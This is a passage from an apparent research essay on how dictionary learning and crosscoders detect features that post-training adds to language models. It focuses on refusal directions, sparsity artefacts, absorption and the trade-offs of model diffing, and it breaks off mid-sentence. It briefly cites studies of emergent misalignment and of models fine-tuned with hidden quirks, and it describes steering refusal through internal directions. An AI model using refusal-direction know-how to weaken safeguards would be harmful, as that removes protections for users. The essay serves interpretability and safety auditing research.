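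*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for a new direction. It compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was almost the same in both, but the refusal directions had very low cosine similarity. The base model's refusal direction also had little effect on the finished chat model, although it could make a version with only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) refuse harmless requests.

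In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using three methods: example answers, example answers with written reasoning, and pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. If post-training only selected a refusal direction that the base model already had, we would expect all three methods to select the same one. The directions were still partly similar. In Gemma 2 9B, those from example answers and from preference pairs had a cosine of 0.72 in the late layers.

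The refusal direction seems to change mainly in supervised fine-tuning. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) estimated the direction after that stage and found that it kept its function under all but one of the later training methods tested. This fits a crosscoder result in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), where supervised fine-tuning added many latents specific to the fine-tuned model and reinforcement learning mostly reweighted shared ones.

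A low cosine between the refusal directions of a base model and its chat version probably overstates the difference. The base version of Llama 3.1 refused only about a fifth of the harmful requests in Du and colleagues' test. Its "refusal direction" may therefore mostly represent dangerous content, while the chat model's also includes the decision to decline. Many base models also lack a chat format, so researchers may have to take the activations from a different kind of token.

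The effects of the refusal direction seem mostly to predate post-training, at least in recent models. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that directions taken from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B also control refusal in the base versions. The later layers of these base models could evidently already turn such a direction into a refusal. In LLaMA 1 the match was looser, and the paper suggests that fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism more.

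Other behaviours may depend more on new effects. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which preference training left a pretrained ability in place but bypassed it. A dictionary trained on a single layer might miss such a change entirely, because that layer's activations could stay the same while later layers used them differently.

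The remaining possibilities are new contexts and new combinations. Galichin and colleagues tested them together in Gemma 2 2B. They selected the base-dictionary latents whose activity increased most on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Then they looked for the weighted sum of each set closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

| Number of latents | Cosine, selected in the chat model | Cosine, selected in the base model |
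|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were in both sets, so harmful requests activate largely different latents after post-training. This is consistent with old directions becoming active in new contexts. In causal tests, the combination of latents selected in the chat model substantially influenced refusal, while the combination selected in the base model had much less effect.

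A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance, since the best combination of 64 random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.17. But the combination accounts for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26). Galichin and colleagues emphasise that this imperfect copy works, though someone who suspects that the direction is new could point to the remaining 74%.

Neither reading is decisive. In the chat-selected set, each doubling from 8 latents onwards added about 0.07 to the cosine, so a longer list would have come closer to the direction, and 2,304 independent latents would have matched it exactly. The 74% could therefore consist of old directions that weren't among the top 64, while the 26% could come from a new direction that overlaps with old latents, as in the (0.8, 0.6) example. *Feature Drift* makes a good case that refusal involves old latents in new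 contexts, but it leaves open whether the model also learned a new direction.

A researcher could classify refusal as reused because the concept and most of its effects are old, or as new because the contexts have changed and the direction probably has too. This choice could greatly change the share of features counted as reused. If post-training changed the contexts of half of a model's features but added no directions, that share would be 100% for someone who counts only new directions as new and 50% for someone who also counts new contexts.

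## Which features dictionary learning finds and which it misses

Researchers can classify only the features that get a latent, even if they agree on what counts as a new feature. SAE training lowers a loss (the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty), so a feature is more likely to get its own latent if that latent would lower the loss more. This depends mostly on the feature's frequency and strength, but some features also fail to get their own latent because of how they relate to other features.

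### How much a latent lowers the loss

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens with strength a, and its direction is perpendicular to everything else in the dictionary. Without a latent for it, the reconstruction misses the feature completely, which adds a² to the squared error each time the feature is active. A latent that reproduced the feature perfectly would remove this error. Averaged over all tokens, it would save about

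p × (mean of a²)

This is approximate because the constant b can absorb the feature's average contribution, but for a rare feature that contribution is tiny.

The sparsity penalty makes the saving smaller. A latent with strength z leaves an error of (a − z)² and adds a penalty of λz. The total is lowest at z = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. Without the latent the cost was a², so the saving on each active token is a² − λa + λ²/4, which is (a − λ/2)². The average over all tokens is

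p × (mean of (a − λ/2)²)

as long as a is above λ/2. For weaker activations the lowest total is at z = 0, and the latent saves nothing. The calculation also gives the size of the penalty's pull towards zero, called shrinkage: each active latent comes out λ/2 too weak.

The table compares four invented features, with λ = 2.

| Feature | Active on | Strength | Saving per 1,000 tokens, no penalty | Saving per 1,000 tokens, with penalty |
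|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, strong | 1 token in 100 | 4 | 160 | 90 |
| Common, weak | 1 token in 100 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Rare, strong | 1 token in 1,000 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| Rare, weak | 1 token in 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

If the dictionary has room for only two latents, the loss is lowest when they represent the features whose latents reduce it most. Without the penalty, those are the two common features, and with it, they are the two strong ones. The rare, weak feature ranks last either way, and under the penalty its latent would reduce the loss only 1/360 as much as the common, strong feature's would. TopK designs have no penalty, but a weak feature is at a similar disadvantage because they keep only the k largest latents on each token.

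The formula does not account for what a feature does. A feature could determine whether a model refuses a request and still save very little if it activates on few tokens or only weakly.

Adding a latent for a feature also reduces the loss less if existing latents can already approximate the feature. In the earlier example, post-training creates the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the dictionary has latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1). At strength 5 the activation is (4, 3). With λ = 2, the two old latents together reduce the loss by 3² + 2² = 13 on each token where the feature is active. A latent for the new direction would reduce it by 4² = 16, so adding it improves the loss by only 3. If the new direction were perpendicular to every latent in the dictionary, the improvement would be 16.

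Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Together, these latents can specify New York City, so the reconstruction keeps the information even though someone counting latents would find no feature for the city.

### Frequency and the size of the dictionary

The best evidence that frequency matters in a large model comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt that ended in the concept, took the five most active latents and had a model label them. A human rater judged whether any label specifically identified the concept.

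Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, and those that appear rarely did not. In all four categories, larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live (not dead) latents, and this held for every dictionary. The three dictionaries had roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so the threshold fell from about one mention in a million tokens to about one in 12 million. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

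The savings formula predicts roughly this pattern. If features are equally strong, N latents go to the N most frequent features. If feature frequencies also follow Zipf's law, the nth most common feature is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one, so the rarest feature with a latent has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues also speculate about a link to Zipf's law.

Their result can't show whether rare concepts lack latents because the dictionary saw few examples of them or because the model learned them poorly. They measured frequency in a stand-in for the dictionary's training text, which closely resembled the model's pretraining text, so a concept that is rare in one is rare in the other. This limitation matters for features that post-training creates, because their frequencies in the two texts can be very different.

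### The dictionary's training text

The choice of training text can determine whether a dictionary finds a feature at all. Suppose a dictionary trains on 500 million tokens, and a feature is active on 1 in 10,000 tokens of conversation and never in other text. The figures below are illustrative. The last column applies the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, which may not hold for features of this kind.

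| Share of conversation in the text | Times the feature is active | Overall frequency | Live latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| 1% | 500 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 million |
| 0% | 0 | Never | No number is enough |

The case in the bottom row happens in practice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies how fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then applied it to conversations with post-trained versions of the model.

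This is a reasonable way to check whether a persona from pretraining has become more active. But this dictionary, like any trained on a base model, was not trained to represent directions that only the post-trained models use. Adding conversations to the training text would not have helped, because the activations would still have come from the base model.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a preliminary report from the group behind *Base LLMs refuse too*, isolated the effect of the training text by comparing two dictionaries trained on activations from the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The dictionary trained on web text could not reconstruct the model's refusal direction from a few interpretable latents. Its most relevant latent was coarse, and steering with it worked less well than steering with the refusal direction itself. The dictionary trained on conversations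 did better at both reconstruction and steering. This is direct evidence that the choice of text alone can make a dictionary miss a feature of a chat model, although it covers only one direction in one model.

The report offers two explanations for the failure on web text. The dictionary may lack the relevant concepts, or it may have split them across many latents. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found something like the second. Its dictionary, trained on general text, had 32,768 latents with 50 active at a time. The latents that best matched the refusal direction were for styles of language, including hedging, deferential bureaucratic language, polite phrasing, apology and the first person. Only one of them produced the opening word that carried the causal effect.

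Someone counting features in that dictionary would find several familiar writing styles and no new features. As in the earlier test on Gemma 2 2B, the old latents could be the real components of a refusal or only the lowest-loss approximation to a new direction.

Dictionaries trained on specialised text also find features that dictionaries trained on general text miss. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these with Gemma Scope, Google's public dictionaries for the same models, which were trained on billions of tokens of general text. At the same size and sparsity, the medical dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for taste sensations.

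The experiments with random dictionaries showed that better reconstruction is weak evidence of better features. O'Neill and colleagues therefore also tested how well a linear function of the activation could predict the reconstruction error. Error that is easy to predict linearly suggests that the dictionary has missed ordinary directions, and the medical dictionaries left less of this kind of error.

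In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) looked at rare concepts more directly. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a web collection, and continued training a general dictionary for Gemma 2B on the retrieved text. As a control, they continued training a copy of the original dictionary on the whole collection. They counted the words that at least one latent strongly promoted in the model's output. The physics dictionary had latents that strongly promoted a much larger share of the words that are rare in physics papers than the control did, and many of the additional words were technical terms. A latent that promotes a word need not match a feature, but the comparison isolates the effect of the training text.

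They also changed how training weighs its errors. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which depends mostly on common material. Their alternative, the tilted loss, is

(1/t) × log(mean of e^(t × loss))

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when t is near zero, and it approaches the largest loss in the batch as t grows. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, while the tilted loss at t = 2 is 2.7. Training therefore puts more weight on the examples the dictionary reconstructs worst. This made the dictionaries better at detecting rare concepts, but individual latents controlled concepts somewhat less precisely.

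The amount of training text matters as well as the kind. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on fewer tokens with references trained on 500 million. The smaller runs often reconstructed nearly as well as the references. But for one dictionary design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Part of this mismatch probably isn't due to the amount of data, because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two runs with different random starting values shared only 30% of their features. Still, a dictionary that reconstructs well may have been trained on far too little text for its features to stabilize.

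### Rare features learn slowly

The savings formula describes the best possible dictionary of a given size, but training may never reach that optimum. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, millions of latents were dead while rarer concepts still had no latent.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss rare features. Training adjusts each latent's direction in small steps, and an isolated feature contributes to the adjustment only when it is active, so the average adjustment is proportional to the feature's frequency, p. Under plain gradient descent, a feature active on one token in 100,000 is learned 10,000 times more slowly than one active on one token in 10. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the adjustments and is common in SAE training, reduces this gap but doesn't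 close it. In the paper's idealised case, the ratio of speeds is still at least the square root of the ratio of frequencies, or 100 in this example.

The proposed method, BeFOND, rescales training adjustments by frequency so that rare and common features are learned at about the same speed. The tests used artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and every dictionary had 16,384 latents, one for each feature. The table gives F1 scores for detecting when features are active. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The "adjusted" scores come from single runs with changes such as restarting dead latents and choosing a better sparsity.

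| Method | All features | Rarest quarter | Rarest quarter, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Penalty on strengths | 0.64 | 0.52 | – |
| Matching pursuit | 0.78 | 0.82 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |

Most standard designs did clearly worse on rare features, even though they had a latent available for every feature and plenty of examples of each. The rarest features were active on about one sample in 2,000, so each appeared around 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples, compared with 500 times in the example with 1% conversation.

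But rare features are not always at a disadvantage. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, did slightly better on rare features than on features overall. Adjusting JumpReLU's training almost quadrupled its score. The ratio between the detection probabilities of common and rare features therefore depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained, and an estimate from one dictionary may be badly wrong for another.

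The gains may also be smaller in real models. On Gemma 2 2B, where nobody knows the true features, Vafaii and colleagues tested how accurately a single latent could identify a concept. The largest BeFOND dictionary reached 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for the best standard design with the same amount of data.

### Absorption

A feature can be common and strong and still lack a reliable latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes how this can happen when one feature is active only if another, more general one is. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a faithful dictionary would use two latents for it, one for "short" and one for "starts with S".

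Suppose the "short" and "starts with S" features both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. Two separate latents incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reproduce their sum with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The loss is lower if the "short" latent includes the "starts with S" direction and the general "starts with S" latent stays inactive on the word "short". Under TopK, merging the two frees one of the k places.

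Chanin and colleagues demonstrated feature absorption with four artificial features. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. When they made one feature active only alongside a second, the direction of the first feature's latent became the sum of the two features' directions, and the second feature's latent was no longer active when the first feature was.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A latent for that specific word was active instead. Removing the second latent's component along the "starts with S" direction eliminated its effect on the model's spelling. Someone reading the labels would have had no reason to suspect that this latent affected spelling.

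Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. A larger dictionary is the obvious way to find rare, specific features, but it will tend to make the general ones less reliable.

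### Too few active latents

Dictionaries can also mix features that tend to occur together. Suppose two features have strength 1 and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the dictionary may use only one latent per token. Half of the tokens with the second feature also have the first. Correct latents reconstruct the second feature perfectly when it is alone and leave a squared error of 1 when both are present, so the average error over tokens with the second feature is 0.5. If the second latent's direction tilts to (0.2, 0.98), the error rises to 0.04 when the feature is alone but falls to 0.61 when both are present, for an average of 0.32. The wrong direction therefore gives the lower loss.

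In one simulation in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), an average of 11 out of 50 features were active at a time. A dictionary with 11 active latents learned every feature. When only 5 latents could be active, each latent mixed in a little of every feature that tended to occur with its own, and a negative amount of every feature that tended to be absent. This dictionary had a lower squared error (2.73) than one built from the correct feature directions with the same limit (4.88). Raising the number of active latents later in training did not fully correct the mixing.

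Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most SAEs in common use have too few active latents. If so, many latents are blurred versions of the features they seem to match. In the simulation, the damage was worst for the most frequent features, which would mostly be reused ones in a dictionary trained on general text. The blurring therefore doesn't necessarily favour reused features.

### What the encoder cannot separate

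The encoder in most SAEs determines whether a latent is active from a single weighted sum of the activation's entries. Vafaii and colleagues prove that for features with overlapping directions, no such sum can give the exact probability that a feature is present, because that probability depends on what else might explain the same evidence.

Their example is a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could have caused. A wet roof is evidence of rain and so makes the sprinkler less likely, even though the lawn is no drier. In their numerical version, making the roof wetter lowers the true probability of the sprinkler from 29% to 3%. The estimate from the best encoder with one weighted sum per latent falls only from 14% to 6%, so it underestimates the probability when the evidence is ambiguous and overestimates it when rain is the obvious explanation.

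The proof covers JumpReLU and the usual form of BatchTopK, but not TopK, in which each latent competes with all the others. It is also unclear how many features are missed because of this limitation. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment in which a better procedure for choosing the active latents did not close the gap in recovered features when the dictionary stayed the same, so learning the right directions seems to have been the harder problem.

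Some of what a model represents may not fit the assumptions of an SAE. A model could represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which is not a feature in the sense of a single direction, and a dictionary would need several latents to cover it. Templeton and colleagues consider such shapes plausible. Someone comparing a base model with its chat version would want to know if post-training had created one. Templeton and colleagues also expect many features to be spread over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of each.

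### Which of these traits new features have

The strongest reason to think new features are harder to find is that an SAE learns only features that are active in its training text. A dictionary trained without conversations will therefore miss any feature that is active only in conversations. The refusal experiment measured the effect of training text. A dictionary trained partly on conversations may also miss new features, but this is an inference, and it depends on how often those features are active in the conversations.

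The features that post-training adds probably overlap with old directions, because the model already has many of them when post-training starts. In Gemma 2 2B, old latents accounted for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, so they would only moderately reduce the benefit of a dedicated latent. Most of the evidence is about refusal, and the overlap could be larger or smaller for other new features. More conversation in the training text would make such features more frequent, but it wouldn't remove the overlap.

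It is less certain whether new features are weak. Base and chat models have similar activations on most tokens of web text, which limits how strong a new feature can be on those tokens. But new features would mostly be active on an assistant's replies, where they could be much stronger.

Absorption plausibly affects broad features of the assistant, though this is inferred from experiments on spelling. Suppose post-training creates a general feature for declining a request, and this feature is active whenever a user's request activates an older feature for bomb-making. The dictionary's loss could then be lower if the bomb-making latent included the direction for declining. The examples given to a labelling model would all be requests about bombs, so researchers would count the latent as reused.

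Some new features should be easy to find. A feature that marks the start of the assistant's turn is active in every conversation, so in chat training data it would be active far more often than most features from pretraining. Researchers have already reported several new features for such markers. A dictionary trained on a chat model's own conversations could therefore be more likely to find some new features than to find the average reused one, while still missing a new feature that matters in one conversation in a million.

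## Telling new features from shared ones by comparing two models

A dictionary trained on a chat model may contain one latent for refusing requests and another for the Golden Gate Bridge, but it doesn't show which of these features the base model already had. Researchers try to find out by comparing the internals of the chat and base models, which they call model diffing.

Model diffing can be treated as a test for new features. A false positive is a reused feature labeled new, which makes the estimated share of reused features too low. A false negative is a new feature labeled reused or missed entirely, which makes the estimate too high. Changes to a method that reduce one error often increase the other.

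### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. Researchers run the base model and the chat model on the same text and record the activations at the same layer of each, x_base and x_chat. The encoder combines both activations into a single strength for each latent, again setting negative results to zero. The two models have separate decoders:

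x̂_base = b_base + z₁d₁,base + z₂d₂,base + …

x̂_chat = b_chat + z₁d₁,chat + z₂d₂,chat + …

Each latent therefore has one strength but two directions. The directions in an ordinary SAE have length one, but here their lengths vary and indicate how much the latent contributes to each model. Apart from constant factors, the original version minimises

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + μ × (sum over latents of zᵢ × (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,chat‖))

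The last term is the sparsity penalty, and crosscoders that use it are called L1 crosscoders. To decide which model a latent belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* uses the relative decoder norm,

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two lengths))

Δ is 1 if the base direction has length zero, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 0 if the chat direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent's base direction can therefore be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. These cut-offs are conventions, and a stricter one for "chat-only" would give fewer false positives and more false negatives.

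The score also doesn't depend on where the directions point. A latent with the base direction (1, 0) and the chat direction (0, 1) would have a Δ of 0.5 and count as shared, even though the two directions are perpendicular. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) note that such latents are in principle another sign of a difference between the models. They found that shared latents whose directions have a low cosine similarity are often active only in specific contexts, typically on a single token.

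### How a reused feature can look new

The sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new when post-training only made it stronger. Suppose a feature has strength 4 in the chat model and 1.5 in the base model, and μ = 2. As in an ordinary SAE, the loss is lowest when each reconstructed contribution is μ/2, or 1, below the true strength. The latent then contributes 3 to the chat model's reconstruction and 0.5 to the base model's. Because the latent has the same activation for both models, its base direction must be a sixth as long as its chat direction. That gives a Δ of 0.92, so the latent counts as chat-only.

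The table shows the same calculation for other strengths in the base model, with the strength in the chat model fixed at 4. The figures are illustrative.

| Strength in base model | Δ without the penalty | Δ with the penalty | Label with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | None |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.92 | Chat-only |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.00 | Chat-only |

In the bottom row, the penalty removes the base direction entirely, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. The base model's activations still contain the feature, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it there, so it becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

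The other artefact, latent decoupling, affects features that the two models use in different but overlapping contexts. Suppose both models have the same direction for apologies and use it in letters to customers. The chat model also uses it after dangerous requests, and the base model also uses it in some contexts where the chat model doesn't. A faithful crosscoder would have three latents with this direction: a shared one for letters, a chat-only one for dangerous requests and a base-only one for the base model's other contexts.

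The crosscoder can use just two latents, a chat-only latent for all of the chat model's apologies and a base-only latent for all of the base model's. In a letter where the feature has strength 1 in both models, the shared latent would incur a penalty of μ × (1 + 1) = 2μ. The separate latents incur μ each, for the same total, and reconstruct the activations just as well. The loss is therefore no lower for the faithful version, which uses more of the dictionary. A researcher would find a chat-only latent for apologies even though the base model uses the same direction in many of the same places.

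Minder and colleagues developed a test for both artefacts, called latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only latent and look for the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimises the sum over tokens of ‖β z d_chat − x_base‖²

They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations, then take the ratio β_base/β_chat, which is near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if the feature is equally present in both. They need the ratio because directions overlap in superposition, so even a truly new direction can fit the base activations slightly. For the feature with strengths 1.5 and 4, the ratio would be about 0.38, which would show that the base model has it too.

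We can tell which artefact is responsible by splitting the base activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, the error. The cause is shrinkage if the latent's direction appears in the error, and decoupling if it appears in the reconstruction, where other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The second limit is fairly generous, since a latent can pass when the base reconstruction contains its direction at 40% of the chat strength.

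### What latent scaling found in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and conversations. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of ordinary shared latents, which points to decoupling, and some had error ratios of about 0.5, which points to shrinkage. Some chat-only latents also had a cosine similarity of 1 with a base-only latent, as in the apology example.

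The same problems appeared in a crosscoder that another group had trained on the same pair of models for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). It explained 77% of the variance with an average of 81 active latents, so latents can be misclassified even when reconstruction is reasonably good.

Replacing the penalty with the BatchTopK rule removes most of the artefacts. The rule limits how many latents can be active but doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so nothing pushes a short base direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a decoupled pair uses two of the limited number of active latents where one shared latent would do.

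The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer latents labelled chat-only, and most of them passed. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues took its 3,176 latents with the highest Δ. At every cut-off they tried, more of these passed than of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. They found similar results for Llama 3 models and for models trained with reinforcement learning.

Minder and colleagues also measured how far the latents close the gap between the two models' predictions, and the results agree. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest Δ closed no more of the gap than the other half. When the L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder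 had therefore captured real differences, but ranking by Δ did not separate them from artefacts.

These results are a reason to distrust any count of new features from an L1 crosscoder without this kind of check. They also show that an uncorrected count can include enough false positives to outweigh a bias towards reused features.

### Old directions in new contexts

Even a crosscoder without artefacts would not show whether chat-tuning created a latent or changed the contexts in which an existing one is active. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation.

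The apology example shows why. The faithful crosscoder has a chat-only latent for apologies after dangerous requests. The base model's activations on those tokens don't contain the apology direction, so latent scaling gives a ratio near zero and the latent counts as chat-specific. But its direction is identical to that of the shared latent for apologies in letters, so the chat model is using an existing direction in new contexts.

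Researchers could compare each chat-only direction with the shared ones and set aside those that match. This would catch exact copies, but it would not settle cases where a chat-only direction happens to be close to a combination of shared ones.

Latents that are active on the tokens that mark dialogue turns are also ambiguous. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these tokens. The tokens matter, because giving the base model the chat model's activations on them alone closed at least as much of the gap as the more specific half of the latents did. But a base model's training does little to teach it what the markers mean, so its activations there would differ from the chat model's even if the chat model used only directions the base model already had to represent, say, the topic of the user's question.

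A crosscoder will therefore tend to show a smaller share of reused features than the transfer experiments with a base model's dictionary, even when both methods work as intended. For example, if refusal consisted only of directions the base model already had, used in new contexts, a crosscoder would correctly assign it chat-only latents, and the base model's dictionary would also correctly reconstruct it.

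### How a new feature can be missed

Crosscoders also have the opposite bias, toward shared latents, because a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error for both models instead of one. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent lowers the loss by 0.6 for each model, for a total of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only latent that lowers the loss by 1.0.

The earlier formula for how much a latent saves gives a rough estimate of this effect. The saving is proportional to how often the feature is active, and it doubles if both models have the feature. If the dictionary is too small for every feature, a new feature therefore has to be active twice as often as an equally strong reused one to get a latent. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, doubling the threshold would halve the number of new features found. Reused features would then be twice as likely to be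 detected as new ones, and a true reuse share of 90% would be measured as about 95%. This assumes that new and reused features are otherwise alike, which they may not be.

Minder and colleagues tried to remove the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents by selecting each model's active latents independently. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise. The bias evidently suppresses false positives as well as new features.

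### Reserving part of the dictionary

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tried a stronger remedy, a dedicated feature crosscoder that divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The latents reserved for A have no direction in B, so training to reduce B's reconstruction error cannot move them towards features that both models have.

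They tested it on artificial activations, for which they knew the true concepts. The activations were built from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, and 102 of these were exclusive to one model or the other. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. It also did better than a design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in which some latents must have the same direction in both models and can be active more often, so that they absorb what the models have in common. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models.

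All three designs learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, though the delay was shorter in the dedicated crosscoder. Researchers who stop training early will therefore tend to find too few exclusive features, even with a design meant to favour them.

The higher recovery rate generally came with more false positives. Some reserved latents matched shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, because an auditor can examine and discard a false positive but can't examine a new feature that the method missed. The trade is less clearly good for estimating the reuse share. The table gives two invented tests for 1,000 features, of which 100 are new, so the true reuse share is 90%.

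| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | New features labelled new | Reused features labelled new | Estimated reuse share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours shared latents | 50% | 99% | 50 | 9 | 94% |
| Reserves room for new ones | 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 82% |

The second test finds almost twice as many of the new features, but its estimate is less accurate. Reused features far outnumber new ones, so a small loss of specificity can affect the estimate more than a large gain in sensitivity.

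A more basic problem with using a dedicated crosscoder to measure reuse is that the researcher decides how many latents are exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model in their main experiments, so 10% of the latents would have been exclusive to one model or the other however much the models shared.

The experiments on real models suggest that many of the reserved latents captured concepts that both models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. Each model had about 6,550 reserved latents, of which more than 4,000 were interpretable. Those that a language model flagged as safety-relevant mostly concerned subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and similar latents often appeared in both models. Other latents with the top exclusivity score were about hiking trails, leap years and a web framework. Jiralerspong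 and Bricken point out that exclusivity applies to the representation rather than the concept. Llama certainly encodes information about leap years, but it may not represent them along a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

The reserved latents also included plausible differences that the standard crosscoder missed. One in Qwen controlled how closely answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. The standard crosscoder found a broader version of the first, but it ranked behind 1,897 other latents in exclusivity by relative norm, so a researcher who examined only the top thousand would have missed it. Both crosscoders explained 81.7% of the variance and had average detection scores of about 88%, so the usual measures of quality did not show that one was better at finding exclusive features.

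Which latents the dedicated crosscoder found also depended partly on chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained it three times with different random starting values. The Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the latents for American superiority, Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in only two runs. A few narrower latents, such as one for the South China Sea, appeared in only one.

These comparisons are between two separately trained chat models, and the results may not carry over to a base model and its chat version. In preliminary experiments on such a pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that it could be hard to isolate the features exclusive to one model with their method.

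### Looking for very small changes

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour noticeably but barely changes its activations, and false negatives should be especially common in those cases. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models that had each acquired one narrow peculiarity. One of them treated a false claim about baking cakes as true, and another gave hints about the word "gold" without stating it.

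Their crosscoder adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

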